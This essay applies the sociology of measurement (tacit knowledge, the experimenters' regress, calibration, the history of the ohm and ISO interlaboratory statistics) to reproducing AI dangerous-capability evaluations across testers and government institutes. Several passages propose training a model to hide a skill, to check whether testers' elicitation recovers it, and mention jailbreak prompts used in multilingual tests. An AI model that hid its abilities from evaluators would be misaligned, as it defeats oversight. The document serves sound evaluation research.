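Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there were plenty of articles. The successful laboratories had all learned from people who had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Two respondents described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

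Part of the trouble was that the experts did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes people who built the laser from a circuit diagram and naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, and its inductance (resistance to sudden changes in current) stopped the laser from working. Visitors to a successful laboratory would have seen the capacitor mounted on a metal frame close to the electrode and copied the arrangement.

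The experts could also be too strict. One laboratory shared the equations for the shape of its electrodes with others and gave them the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory found this impossible. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded completely.

Some laboratories also kept secrets. They competed for grants and ideas, and although they rarely turned visitors away, many answered only the questions a visitor thought to ask. One scientist said to Collins that he had told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

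Sociologists call knowledge of this kind tacit. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of it as knowledge that people have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. The distinction matters a great deal in practice, because knowledge that has only gone unstated, such as the fact that the wire must be short, can be written down by anyone once someone has noticed it. Collins mentions a later article that gave scale drawings, photographs and even manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow it, but first telephoned its authors, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know whether that laser worked.

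The study therefore shows that early written instructions were not enough for this device, but it leaves open whether better ones could be. Collins thought the case unusually favourable to his thesis because the field was new and its skills were visible in hardware. Secrecy and tacit knowledge also both led to failed copies, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Two later studies extend the point beyond lasers. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if bomb design stopped and no new generation of designers learned the craft, later builders would partly have to reinvent the weapon. Collins (2001) examined the measurement of how long a piece of sapphire rings after someone sets it vibrating. Western laboratories took some twenty years to repeat a Russian result, and he attributes part of the delay to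 tacit knowledge. He distinguishes knowledge that people hide, details that one side thinks too unimportant to mention, skills that a person has to show rather than describe, things that experts do without noticing that they matter, and things that nobody can describe. A contract could require people to share what they hide, and a visit could pass on most of the rest.

### When nobody knows the right answer

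A laboratory could tell when its laser had failed, but physicists looking for gravitational waves in the early 1970s could not tell whether their detectors had. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland had hung up large aluminium cylinders that should vibrate very slightly when a wave passed, and he reported signals that appeared in distant detectors at the same moment. Other groups built their own detectors and found nothing.

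Their failure could mean that no waves were strong enough to detect, or that their detectors were not good enough. To know whether a detector is good, one has to check whether it gives the right result. But the right result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, and finding that out requires a good detector. Collins calls this circle the experimenters' regress. In *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Perovic (2017) summarises it by saying that people consider an instrument good because it produces good results, and vice versa, so only an agreement from outside the experiment can break the circle.

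A simple probability example shows how the circle works. Suppose that a good detector finds waves if they exist, that a bad one finds nothing either way, and that two physicists each give a new detector a 50% chance of being good. One is 90% sure that the waves exist, and the other is only 10% sure. The detector finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the believer is still 82% sure of the waves but now thinks the detector is probably bad, with only a 9% chance of being good. After the same result, the sceptic's confidence in the detector falls only from 50% to 47%.

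The reasoning is not completely circular, though. If six independent laboratories all found nothing, the same calculation would lower the believer's confidence to about 12%. To stay convinced, the believer would have to argue that the laboratories shared a mistake, which is quite possible when they copy each other's designs.

The dispute over Weber's early findings ended around 1975 for most physicists. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981) argues that the negative results were ambivalent, since each could also reflect a lack of skill, and that the dispute ended because scientists published strong negative interpretations of them. Richard Garwin made the first unambivalent statements, and others seemed to follow. Weber and his supporters never accepted the conclusion.

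Collins's *Changing Order* compares the laser, gravitational waves and some experiments on the paranormal. Feiten's course handout, *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, presents the laser as Kuhn's normal science and the waves as an extraordinary phase. Trevor Pinch (2013), a sociologist who had written a book with Collins, sees a tension between the laser and gravitational-wave cases. The account of tacit knowledge in the first is realist, because it assumes that some lasers really work and others don't, while the regress in the second is constructivist, because agreement between scientists takes the place of such a fact. One way to ease the tension is to limit the regress to the minority of measurements where people disagree about what a correct result would be and have no other way to check the instrument.

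### From the test to real use

An instrument can work perfectly and still mislead people about what will happen outside the test. In a 1993 article on the sociology of testing, Pinch pointed out that engineers test a technology before use, during use and after something has gone wrong, and that each time they have to project from the test to actual use. That projection depends on a judgement that the two are similar in the respects that matter. Two situations are never similar in every respect, so someone has to choose which respects matter, and the test result doesn't determine that choice.

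After the Challenger accident of 1986, Richard Feynman put a piece of the space shuttle's rubber seal into a glass of ice water and showed that it was slow to spring back. The glass resembled the launch pad in temperature, but not in pressure, vibration or the size of the seal. The demonstration convinced people because they already had reason to think that cold was what mattered.

Nuclear missiles are a harder case, because almost nobody can compare a test with real use. MacKenzie interviewed missile designers, officers and senior officials for his 1990 book about them, *Inventing Accuracy*. In 1962, the United States launched a missile with a live warhead from a submarine in a test called Frigate Bird, but a treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere the following year. After that, the military had to judge the weapons from flights with dummy warheads, typically from California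 to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific. Missiles fired at the Soviet Union would have flown north over the Arctic, through a slightly different gravitational field.

The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the target inside which half the warheads land. Suppose test flights give a radius of 100 metres, with the misses scattered evenly around the target. Now suppose the northern route pushes every warhead 200 metres to one side and the scatter stays the same. Only about 7% would then land within 100 metres, instead of 50%. Further flights to Kwajalein would measure the scatter more and more precisely without revealing the push. Critics and defenders of missile accuracy argued over just this kind of error in the early 1980s. (The distances here are invented.)

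People could use the same doubt to argue for almost any policy. A student essay published on MIT OpenCourseWare quotes MacKenzie on how people used the uncertainty about accuracy to argue for manned bombers, cancelling the MX missile, radio guidance and larger warheads.

MacKenzie (1998) also argues, in *The Certainty Trough*, that uncertainty about a technology first falls and then rises with distance from the people who produce the knowledge, so it is an oversimplification to say that confidence grows with familiarity. The producers know the weaknesses of their tests. People who use the results, or whose institutions depend on the technology, see fewer of these weaknesses and are more confident. Those who are hostile to the technology, or committed to a rival, are the least certain of all. This last group includes Barry Goldwater, who preferred bombers and made the reliability of missiles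 an issue in the 1964 presidential campaign.

A reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), objects that the trough's horizontal axis mixes distance from the tests with politics, such as which branch of the military someone serves in or whether they are running for president. The criticism is fair, since Goldwater's doubts probably owed more to his support for bombers than to his distance from the guidance laboratories. The trough is a sketch based on interviews and a few other studies, so it doesn't support quantitative estimates.

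### Calibration with known signals

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied to Collins in 1994 that physicists can escape the regress by an ordinary method, calibration. Before looking for an unknown signal, they feed the instrument a known one and see whether it responds. Weber's critics gave their aluminium bars small electrical pushes of known strength, and the detectors registered them. Without assuming anything about whether gravitational waves would turn up, the critics had shown that their detectors worked.

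Weber and his critics also disagreed about how to analyze the data. Weber used an unusual algorithm, while most of his critics used one that was better at finding the known calibration pulses. Weber answered that his algorithm found more of the real signals. That argument comes close to using the result to prove that the instrument works. According to Franklin, the critics also ran Weber's algorithm on their own data and still found no signals.

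In the probability example, a successful calibration might raise the chance that the detector is good from 50% to 95%. If the detector then finds nothing, the believer's confidence in the waves falls from 90% to about 31%, because the believer can no longer easily blame the detector.

Collins answered that the known signal has to resemble the unknown one, which is Pinch's problem of similarity applied to testing the detector. An electrical push acts on one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave would act on all of it. On a Cardiff University page about his work, Collins argues that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the electrical pulses as a fair substitute. According to the page, a theory Weber published in 1984 seems to rule out some other substitutes too. For someone who rejects the substitute, the chance that the detector is good stays at 50%, and the disagreement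 remains unresolved.

Still, not every objection is equally reasonable. Weber accepted the pulses at the time, and rejecting them would have required new physics. The critics also had evidence that did not depend on any substitute signal. Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* describes how Weber had reported coincidences between two detectors whose data were recorded four hours apart. No single wave could have caused these coincidences, so his method had found signals where there could be none. It is much easier to agree on the right answer when there should be no signal.

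Franklin seems to have the stronger argument about Weber, but only under certain conditions. Calibration breaks the regress when testers know independently what the test signal is, when the instrument should respond to it as it would to a real signal, and when both sides accept this before they see the result. Calibration doesn't settle whether the instrument measures something that matters outside the laboratory, or how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts on it.

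### Public criticism across communities

The philosopher Helen Longino accepts more of the sociologists' premises than Franklin does. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argues that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. A fever is evidence of infection for a doctor who assumes that infections cause fevers. People rarely notice an assumption that everyone around them shares, so even a whole community of careful people can miss it. Someone who doesn't share the assumption is more likely to notice it.

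For Longino, objectivity is therefore a property of communities, and comes in degrees. She gives four conditions for it:

- There are recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- Critics and defenders share at least some standards to which both can appeal.
- The community changes its beliefs over time in response to criticism.
- Qualified people have equal intellectual authority, so that nobody wins an argument through power or position.

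Longino's account breaks the regress only indirectly. Her conditions don't tell a physicist whether a detector works, but criticism brings out calibrations and checks that the original team didn't think of. According to Collins, the dispute ends through an agreement that comes from outside the experiment. Longino's account contributes more here, because it gives a reason to trust such an agreement more if it came from open criticism than if one side controlled the money or the journals. Weber's case does fairly well by this measure, since his critics argued with him in public and examined his data, and he replied. But Collins's account of Garwin's influence suggests that authority was not quite equal.

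The second condition limits Longino's reply to Barnes and Bloor. If two communities shared no standards at all, neither could effectively criticise the other. Longino assumes only some overlap between communities' standards, not a viewpoint outside every community. Kuhn's five shared criteria suggest that scientists usually have this overlap. It is less clear that scientists and courts, for example, share enough standards, because a court also has to consider fairness to the parties and the cost of delay.

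### Predictions for AI evaluations

None of these authors was writing about dangerous-capability evaluations, but their accounts lead to predictions about what happens when an outside tester takes over a developer's test.

- From Collins's work on lasers: testers who work with the staff who made a test will come closer to the original result than testers who receive only files and documents. The gap should be widest where people use judgement, as in elicitation and expert grading. It should be narrow for automatically scored tests with a shared harness, because copying software is more like receiving the laser than its circuit diagram. The prediction fails if strangers with only the files do just as well on the tests that depend on judgement.
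- From the regress: when testers get different scores for a model whose true ability nobody knows, people who expect danger will blame the low score on weak elicitation, and people who expect safety will blame the high score on a flawed test. Repeating the same runs won't bring them together. If both sides regularly named a decisive check in advance and the losing side accepted the outcome, the regress would matter little here.
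- From Franklin: testers can calibrate with a known ability, for example by training a model to hide a skill and then checking whether their elicitation recovers it. Testers who pass the same check should agree more closely about new models. If they disagree as much as before, Collins's objection gains support, since a skill hidden on purpose may not resemble one that a model has but rarely shows.
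- From Pinch: once testers have reproduced a score, the argument will move to whether the test resembles real use, and people with different practical experience will disagree about it. In the invented test with twenty simulated networks, water engineers and a developer's staff should differ on how realistic the networks are. Close agreement between such groups, reached without consulting each other, would count against this.
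- From MacKenzie: people who build evaluations will express more doubt about them than the managers and officials who rely on the results, and committed opponents will express the most. A survey would need to record closeness to the tests separately from any stake in the outcome. Confidence that rose steadily with closeness, among people with similar stakes, would contradict the trough.
- From Kuhn, and from Barnes and Bloor: a standard will win acceptance more easily among people with training similar to its makers', even when everyone sees the same evidence of its quality. Studies of who evaluates AI can show how much training the groups have in common. The prediction fails if engineers, lawyers and biologists accept and reject the same standards for the same reasons. Adoption alone is weak evidence either way, since a body may use a standard because the law requires it or because the instruments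 come with it, as historians of measurement such as Theodore Porter, Bruno Latour and Joseph O'Connell have described.
- From Longino: outsiders will trust an evaluation more, and its makers will find more of its faults, if critics with different backgrounds can examine it and the makers have to respond. It would count against her if evaluations opened to such criticism stayed the same, or if the changes made them no better at predicting what models do in use. Her account also gives a reason for caution about easy acceptance. A developer and an institute whose staff trained together may agree quickly because they share an assumption that neither has noticed.

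## How measurement standards spread beyond their makers

Some standards work well outside the community that made them. Anyone can connect a voltmeter to a battery and read off a number. Connelly and Chang note in *Galvanometers and the Many Lives of Scientific Instruments* that most people who use such meters today have no clear understanding of the theory or the parts inside. These people use the standard without its makers' training, which should be difficult on the sociologists' account. The history of electrical measurement explains how this became possible and suggests what AI evaluation would need for the same to happen.

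### Electrical units

The telegraph spread in the 1840s and 1850s without common units. Each company had its own standard of resistance, and engineers mostly measured voltage in multiples of one common type of battery (Jayson, 2015, *The Daniell Cell, Ohm's Law and the Emergence of the International System*). These differences could mislead crews looking for a break in an undersea cable. If a cable has a resistance of 10 units per mile and a crew using the manufacturer's unit measures 500 units between the shore and the fault, the fault is 50 miles out. If the crew's unit is 5% larger, they will measure 476 units and search more than two miles from the right place. Hunt (2020), in *Units and Standards*, writes that before engineers agreed on standards, precise electrical results were hardly usable outside the place where they were measured.

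In 1861, the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee to propose a unit of resistance, with members including the physicists William Thomson and James Clerk Maxwell. *Standardization of the Ohm as a Unit of Electrical Resistance, 1861-1867* (Grant and Thompson) reports that they considered many standards made of wire and one made from a column of mercury. The committee chose to derive the ohm from units of length, mass and time, so that electrical and mechanical power would have the same unit. Electronics World (1964) calculates that the electrical and mechanical units of power would have differed by a factor of about 25 if the committee had adopted the common battery and a mile of copper wire as standards.

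Laboratories needed a physical standard as well as a definition to measure in ohms. The committee therefore sponsored experiments to find the resistance of particular pieces of wire in the new unit, and various laboratories received these wires as standards. In a 1993 article on metrology, the science of measurement, Joseph O'Connell argued that a unit becomes universal only because people carry certified objects like these wires from place to place and compare them. Two laboratories agree about the ohm because a series of comparisons links each one's resistor to the same object.

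Physical standards need maintenance too. The committee's wires were not completely stable, and in 1878 the American physicist Henry Rowland found that the value assigned to one of them was 1.5% off. Any laboratory that had copied this wire had copied the error, and there were no national laboratories where it could have had its copy checked.

National institutes later took on this work. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Metrology organization and connection chain* describes how an institute maintains a country's standards, passes them on to users through successive calibrations and compares them with those of other countries. A company might send its best resistor to the institute, which measures it and returns it with a certificate. The company's laboratory then uses the resistor as a reference standard to check its working standards, which it uses in turn to check the meters on the factory floor.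 NIST described such an arrangement in a circular when it was still the National Bureau of Standards.

Each comparison in a calibration chain adds some error. If three comparisons have independent errors of 0.01%, 0.03% and 0.1%, the combined error is √(0.01² + 0.03² + 0.1²), or about 0.105%. Nearly all of it comes from the 0.1% error, so reducing the other two would barely lower the total.

Some laboratories no longer depend on a calibration chain for every unit. Wallard (2000) recalls that in the 1960s most national institutes were virtually the only calibration laboratory in their country, whereas companies can now buy high-quality quantum standards. A Josephson device, for example, produces a voltage that depends only on a microwave frequency, a whole number and two constants of nature. Its owner can reproduce the volt without another laboratory's standard, but still has to compare the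 device with others to find faults.

The sociologist of science Bruno Latour (1999), in *Give Me a Laboratory and I Will Raise the World*, argues that laboratories exist to undo the difference between what is inside them and what is outside. His main example is Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine, which worked on farms as long as farmers adopted some of the laboratory's practices, such as disinfection, exact timing and record-keeping. He compares scientific facts to trains, which can go only where someone has laid rails. His *Science in Action* treats metrology as the work of extending and maintaining those rails. On this view, a developer's test will work at an outside institute only if the institute also adopts enough of the developer's laboratory, including the software, the settings and some of the routines.

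*Ceremonies of Measurement* (Schaffer, 2017) challenges the old assumption that measurement crosses cultural boundaries unusually well. O'Connell's and Latour's accounts also explain agreement better than accuracy, because a network can spread a wrong value as widely as a right one. The ohm also had an advantage over AI evaluation, because few telegraph companies stood to gain from a false value, whereas an AI developer may well gain from a low danger score.

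### Fixed rules in place of trust

The American historian Theodore Porter, who calls quantification "a technology of distance", asked in his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers* why so many professions adopted fixed numerical rules. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) argues that people insist on impersonal rules mainly in response to distrust, though he sees some truth in the common explanation that the professions wanted to be like physics. Members of a small, close group can rely on unwritten knowledge and on each other's judgement. Once powerful outsiders start to question the group, its members need rules that strangers can check, because a rule leaves less room for bias or favouritism.

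Porter concludes that following strict rules can be a sign of weakness, since a profession with enough prestige can just give its opinion. American accountants are one of his examples. In the 1920s and 1930s, some of the profession's leaders argued that figures alone were often misleading and that investors would do better to rely on an accountant's judgement. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence without standard categories, and the accountants largely lost the argument. They had to set up their own standards board to keep a government agency from dictating everything. In Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number*, Porter adds that experts left to themselves would apply their knowledge flexibly and make exceptions.

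If Porter is right, we can expect AI developers to adopt more numerical rules as outsiders gain power over them. The evidence so far is mixed. The EU's code of practice calls for measurable risk tiers, which fits his thesis, but Anthropic has moved from yes-or-no thresholds towards an overall assessment. Outside pressure on the company may still be weak, or its tests may not yet support a fixed number. Porter's thesis also explains only why people adopt rules, so it can't tell us whether the rules measure the right thing.

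A dispute over a Californian dam shows how a shared rule can fail. A 1936 US law required the Army Corps of Engineers to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before it could go ahead. Electricity companies and railways that disliked the Corps's dams and canals attacked its figures, and the Corps had to explain its sampling methods, traffic forecasts and interest rates to Congress. Rivalry between government agencies caused worse problems. Both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River. Under a presidential directive, the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control would decide which agency got the project.

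The two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open political fight lasted more than a decade. The directive set a criterion but no common procedure for applying it, so each agency could follow it and still claim the dam. A law that forbids releasing models above a certain danger level but lets each tester choose its own test could fail in the same way.

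Officials then tried to prevent such fights by making the methods uniform. According to Porter, they also had to recruit experts, increasingly academic economists, to apply the methods. Written rules reduced the need to trust particular people but did not remove it, much as written instructions were not enough for the laser builders.

People also try to game rules. In Porter's example of tax law, accountants look for loopholes, the authorities write new regulations to close them, and the accountants then study those. Less deliberately, people start to study whatever suits the method. Porter finds that some social sciences narrowed their subject matter to fit statistics. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, similarly warns that automatic grading can push evaluators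 towards abilities that a machine can easily score.

### Measuring disagreement between testers

Metrologists can measure how well a test travels by giving the same sample to several laboratories. ISO's *Precision of test methods* (1986), an early standard from the International Organization for Standardization, starts from the fact that tests on apparently identical material, under apparently identical conditions, generally give different results. In the current design, which ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) sets out, each laboratory makes several independent measurements of the sample. Statisticians then separate two sources of variation:

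reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

The repeatability variance measures how much results vary within one laboratory. The between-laboratory variance measures how much the laboratories' long-run averages differ. The sum of the two is the expected variance among single results from different laboratories.

Suppose three testers each run the same suite of dangerous-capability tasks ten times on the same model. Each tester's scores have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the capability threshold is a score of 55%.

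| Tester | Mean score | Standard error of the mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42% | 0.95 points | Below threshold |
| B | 50% | 0.95 points | Below threshold |
| C | 58% | 0.95 points | Above threshold |

The average of the three means is 50%, and their variance is (8² + 0² + 8²) / 2 = 64. Chance accounts for 3² / 10 = 0.9 of this, because even ten runs don't give a tester's exact long-run average. Subtracting it leaves a between-tester variance of 63.1. Adding the repeatability variance of 9 gives a reproducibility variance of 72.1, so the reproducibility standard deviation is √72.1, or about 8.5 points.

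Anyone who saw only one tester's report would be badly misled. Each mean has a 95% margin of error of about two points, so tester C is confident that the model is above the threshold and tester A is even more confident that it is below. More runs would make both more confident without bringing their means closer together. Two single results from the same tester will differ by less than about 8 points in 95% of cases, but for two results from different testers the figure is about 24 points. The 24-point figure is itself a rough estimate because, with only three testers, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of their means runs from about 4 to about 50 points.

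Applying the method to AI raises some problems. ISO specifies that it is for procedures that several laboratories already use regularly in a standard form. If tester C allowed ten attempts at each task and tester A allowed one, they were running different tests, and the 63.1 partly reflects that difference. The testers also need the same sample, which here is the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what a tester needs to specify about it, including its exact version, any extra training, the means of access, the settings, the tools and the limits on use. The international network warns that even with all of these fixed, different hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

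Averaging is also riskier here than in chemistry. A chemist's errors may go in either direction, but poor elicitation nearly always lowers an AI model's score. If, for example, C's records show that the model solved the tasks without finding the answers online, then A and B probably failed to draw out its full ability. The right response would be to find out what C did differently rather than report 50%.

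Testers could agree closely on a score and still be wrong. ISO distinguishes precision, how closely results agree with each other, from trueness, how close their average is to a true or accepted value. Nobody has an independent value for a new model's ability to attack a water company, so the experimenters' regress can return even when all the testers agree.

### Shared software and written practice

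AI evaluation has developed common software further than any other part of a measurement system. The UK's AISI made the Inspect software open source in May 2024. Testers use it to set up multi-step tests, run them on models from different companies, score the answers and keep detailed logs. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial, METR built its evaluation platform on it, and other government institutions have adopted it. The institute reported these examples in its own publicity, where it is unlikely to mention anyone who tried Inspect and gave it up. Still, replacing an in-house system takes a lot of work, so Apollo's decision is good evidence that the software is useful to outsiders.

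Inspect removes some possible differences between testers A and C because they can share code and compare their logs line by line, but their prompts may still differ in quality. Sharing software can also spread an error, as copying the faulty wire did. If a bug marks correct answers as wrong, every tester will get the same falsely low score, and the reproducibility variance will look excellent despite the error.

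Running large tests takes much more than a framework. The institute has therefore also published an *Engineering Playbook*, which covers five layers:

- Evaluate: the testing framework itself.
- Isolate: ways to run the tests safely, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- Connect: a system between researchers and the companies whose models they use, so that an organisation can audit requests and control costs.
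- Run: the machines, data and computing power that researchers work with.
- Scale: the use of supercomputers to host the largest models whose weights are public.

According to the institute, teams rarely document this work and usually develop it from scratch. The playbook therefore writes down some of the kind of knowledge that the laser builders could get only from visits. It can't supply computers or staff, and a small regulator may be unable to use much of it.

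Written procedures also exist, at least for simple tests. Under the international network's guide, testers should use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model they compare. The guide allows more variation in prompts and settings, because a prompt that suits one model may not bring out the ability of another. That is sensible, but differences in prompts and settings are also the most likely to make testers' scores diverge.

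The guide also recommends keeping full logs and recording the model version, hosting company, code version and all relevant settings. It recommends dividing the test questions into a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and 20–30% for the final score. In the invented test with twenty networks, the final score would rest on only four to six of them, so a single network could move the result by 17 to 25 percentage points. The guide describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and they suit large question sets better.

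The guide covers only existing automated tests, and leaves out how to build new ones and how to interpret results. It also excludes human uplift studies, expert assessments and tests of agents (models that use tools over many steps), though it says many of its practices apply to agents too. Two testers could follow it closely and still disagree about what a score means or who should set the threshold.

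NIST's guidance is at a similar stage. Its January 2026 draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge", and the practices it sets out are voluntary. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft describes automated benchmarks as most suitable for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less suitable for work that involves people. Helping a novice make a weapon falls in the second group. A comment from Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective, because accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

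A second NIST document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Suppose a model always solves the same nine of the twenty invented networks and never solves the other eleven. Its benchmark accuracy is 45%, and repeating the test will not change that. But if the twenty are a random sample of small company networks, the standard error of 45% as an estimate for all such networks is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 20), or about 11 points, so the true figure could easily be 30% or 60%. Two testers may therefore get the same score and still know little about the threat the model poses.

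NIST also proposes a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. It tried the approach on data from 22 language models and three public benchmarks. The language models averaged about 83% on both simple-table tasks and logical-validity tasks, but they answered individual questions about tables more consistently. Evaluators could extend the statistical model to include differences between testers, which matter most for transfer.

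### Reference tasks and models

A resistor is useful as a reference because its value is known and it can be measured repeatedly. A test question is less durable because it can leak into training data once published. But if it stays secret, outside testers can't use it to check their own methods.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a programme in which organisations submit a private dataset and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests itself. It uses common metrics and scoring, and publishes the scores with a measure of uncertainty. The programme started in July 2026 with three tests and results from a single model, though NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks and datasets. It covers AI in general rather than dangerous capabilities. Developers get a score from NIST but no better test of their own, unlike in a calibration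 chain, where a company that sends a resistor to a national institute can afterwards make better measurements itself.

DualChem, a chemistry test from October 2026, is more closely related to dangerous capabilities. Scale AI, which makes data and tests for AI, worked with NIST's centre to develop the test's 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models, which averaged about 50% correct, and that the best scored about 67%. The questions are not public. DualChem could become a reference task if several institutes ran it on the same models and got the same scores, but these first scores come from one of its makers.

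In an undated draft, NIST argues that no single meaningful method can measure all of AI. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, from August 2026, that helps organisations design their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. Tailored tests may well have better construct validity, but they make results harder to compare, as they did on the Kings River. As a compromise, each tester could add a small common set of tasks to its own.

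Testers also need reference models. Everyone would run the same fixed model at fixed settings and compare the result with an agreed score to check that their equipment works. Models with public weights are obvious candidates, since anyone can keep an exact copy. The file won't drift as the committee's wires did, but the software and hardware that run it can change, and the international network notes that answers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A reference model also becomes less useful as new models improve. Getting the right score from an old model that can write only short programs does not show that a tester can get the best performance from a new one that works alone for hours.

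For calibration, the network advises testers to check that results on their small exploratory set broadly match the developer's scores or other published ones, and to investigate large discrepancies. This will catch a badly broken set-up but little else. The guide suggests starting with two to five exploratory questions. On five questions, tester A's set-up would solve about two on average and tester C's about three, so the check would rarely tell them apart. Because the check also makes the developer's score the reference value, a tester who keeps adjusting the set-up until it matches that score may reproduce the developer's mistake, and the agreement will then look like independent confirmation.

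### Checking the testers

In other fields, proficiency tests reveal such problems. An organiser sends every laboratory the same sample without revealing its value and compares their answers. For AI, the sample could be a model trained to hide a skill, and the organiser would see which testers missed it. NIST's new programme does the opposite, using one tester and, in time, many models. Joint tests by members of the international network come closer to a proficiency test, but comparing results can't show who is right unless someone knows the answer.

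Accreditation would let people rely on a tester without repeating this check themselves. An independent body inspects a laboratory's staff, equipment and methods, and other people then accept the laboratory's certificates. The page describing ISO (2019), the previous edition of the interlaboratory standard, lists accreditation bodies and organisers of proficiency tests among the standard's users. An accreditor of AI testers could already check whether they keep logs, record model versions and separate tuning questions from final ones, because the international network's guide covers all three. Judging whether a tester is good at elicitation would be much harder. The accreditor would need proficiency tests that have known answers and cover abilities similar to those people worry about, and would have to replace the tests as models improve.

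## The same test run by different testers

The international network of government AI institutes has run three joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Its members wanted to improve their methods rather than rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The exercises mostly used models with public weights, which any member could run without asking a developer.

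| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran them | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore (the US alone for the 14 languages) | The model and the questions |
| February 2025, languages | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts about five kinds of harm, in ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia reran one language each | Prompts and settings |
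| February 2025, cybersecurity | Mistral Large | The Cybench tasks and a French test | UK | Prompts, number of attempts and length of each attempt |
| July 2025, data leaks and fraud | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | Tasks, simulated tools and agent software |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | Two unnamed open models | The Cybench and Intercode tasks | UK, EU AI Office and Australia | A common baseline, with one setting changed at a time |

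### School maths in three institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, began with tests unrelated to danger. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0 asks questions about short texts, some of which have no answer. The network thought both were probably too easy for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. These tests are a favourable case for transfer because the questions are short and have known answers that a program can score.

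For the maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean staff used the same eight examples, but their scores differed by more than six percentage points.

| Institute | Maths, first score | Maths, after debugging | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |

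Staff from the three institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to the parser, the part of the program that picks the final answer out of the model's text. A limit that is too low cuts the model off before it reaches an answer. A parser that looks for "1250" may mark a correct answer as wrong if the model writes "1,250 dollars". After the staff fixed these problems, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and the standard deviation of the three scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

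The institutes could agree on the cause because it was visible in the logs. Anyone who sees a correct answer marked wrong will accept that the score is too low, whatever they expected of the model. But 89.9% was believable, and Singapore's staff would have had little reason to doubt it if they had worked alone.

On the reading test, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The British staff gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and the Singaporean staff added four examples. The Americans had the model reason step by step and spent extra time writing detailed instructions for this test. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British score, though both institutes estimated their own uncertainty at less than half a point.

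Debugging can't remove this gap, because nobody made a mistake. If the test had measured a dangerous skill and the capability threshold had been 80%, only the American institute would have found that the model crossed it. The network's members reported a range of scores across prompting strategies, which describes the model better than any single figure. They also discussed registering methods before a test, which would show that the institutes planned to elicit the model differently. The institutes would still have to decide how much elicitation effort is appropriate.

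### The same answers, different graders

For the February 2025 exercise, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes translated questions about crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports 6,000 new translated prompts. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups. These reruns were the nearest thing to a replication, but the main findings later published in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) don't compare them with Singapore's results.

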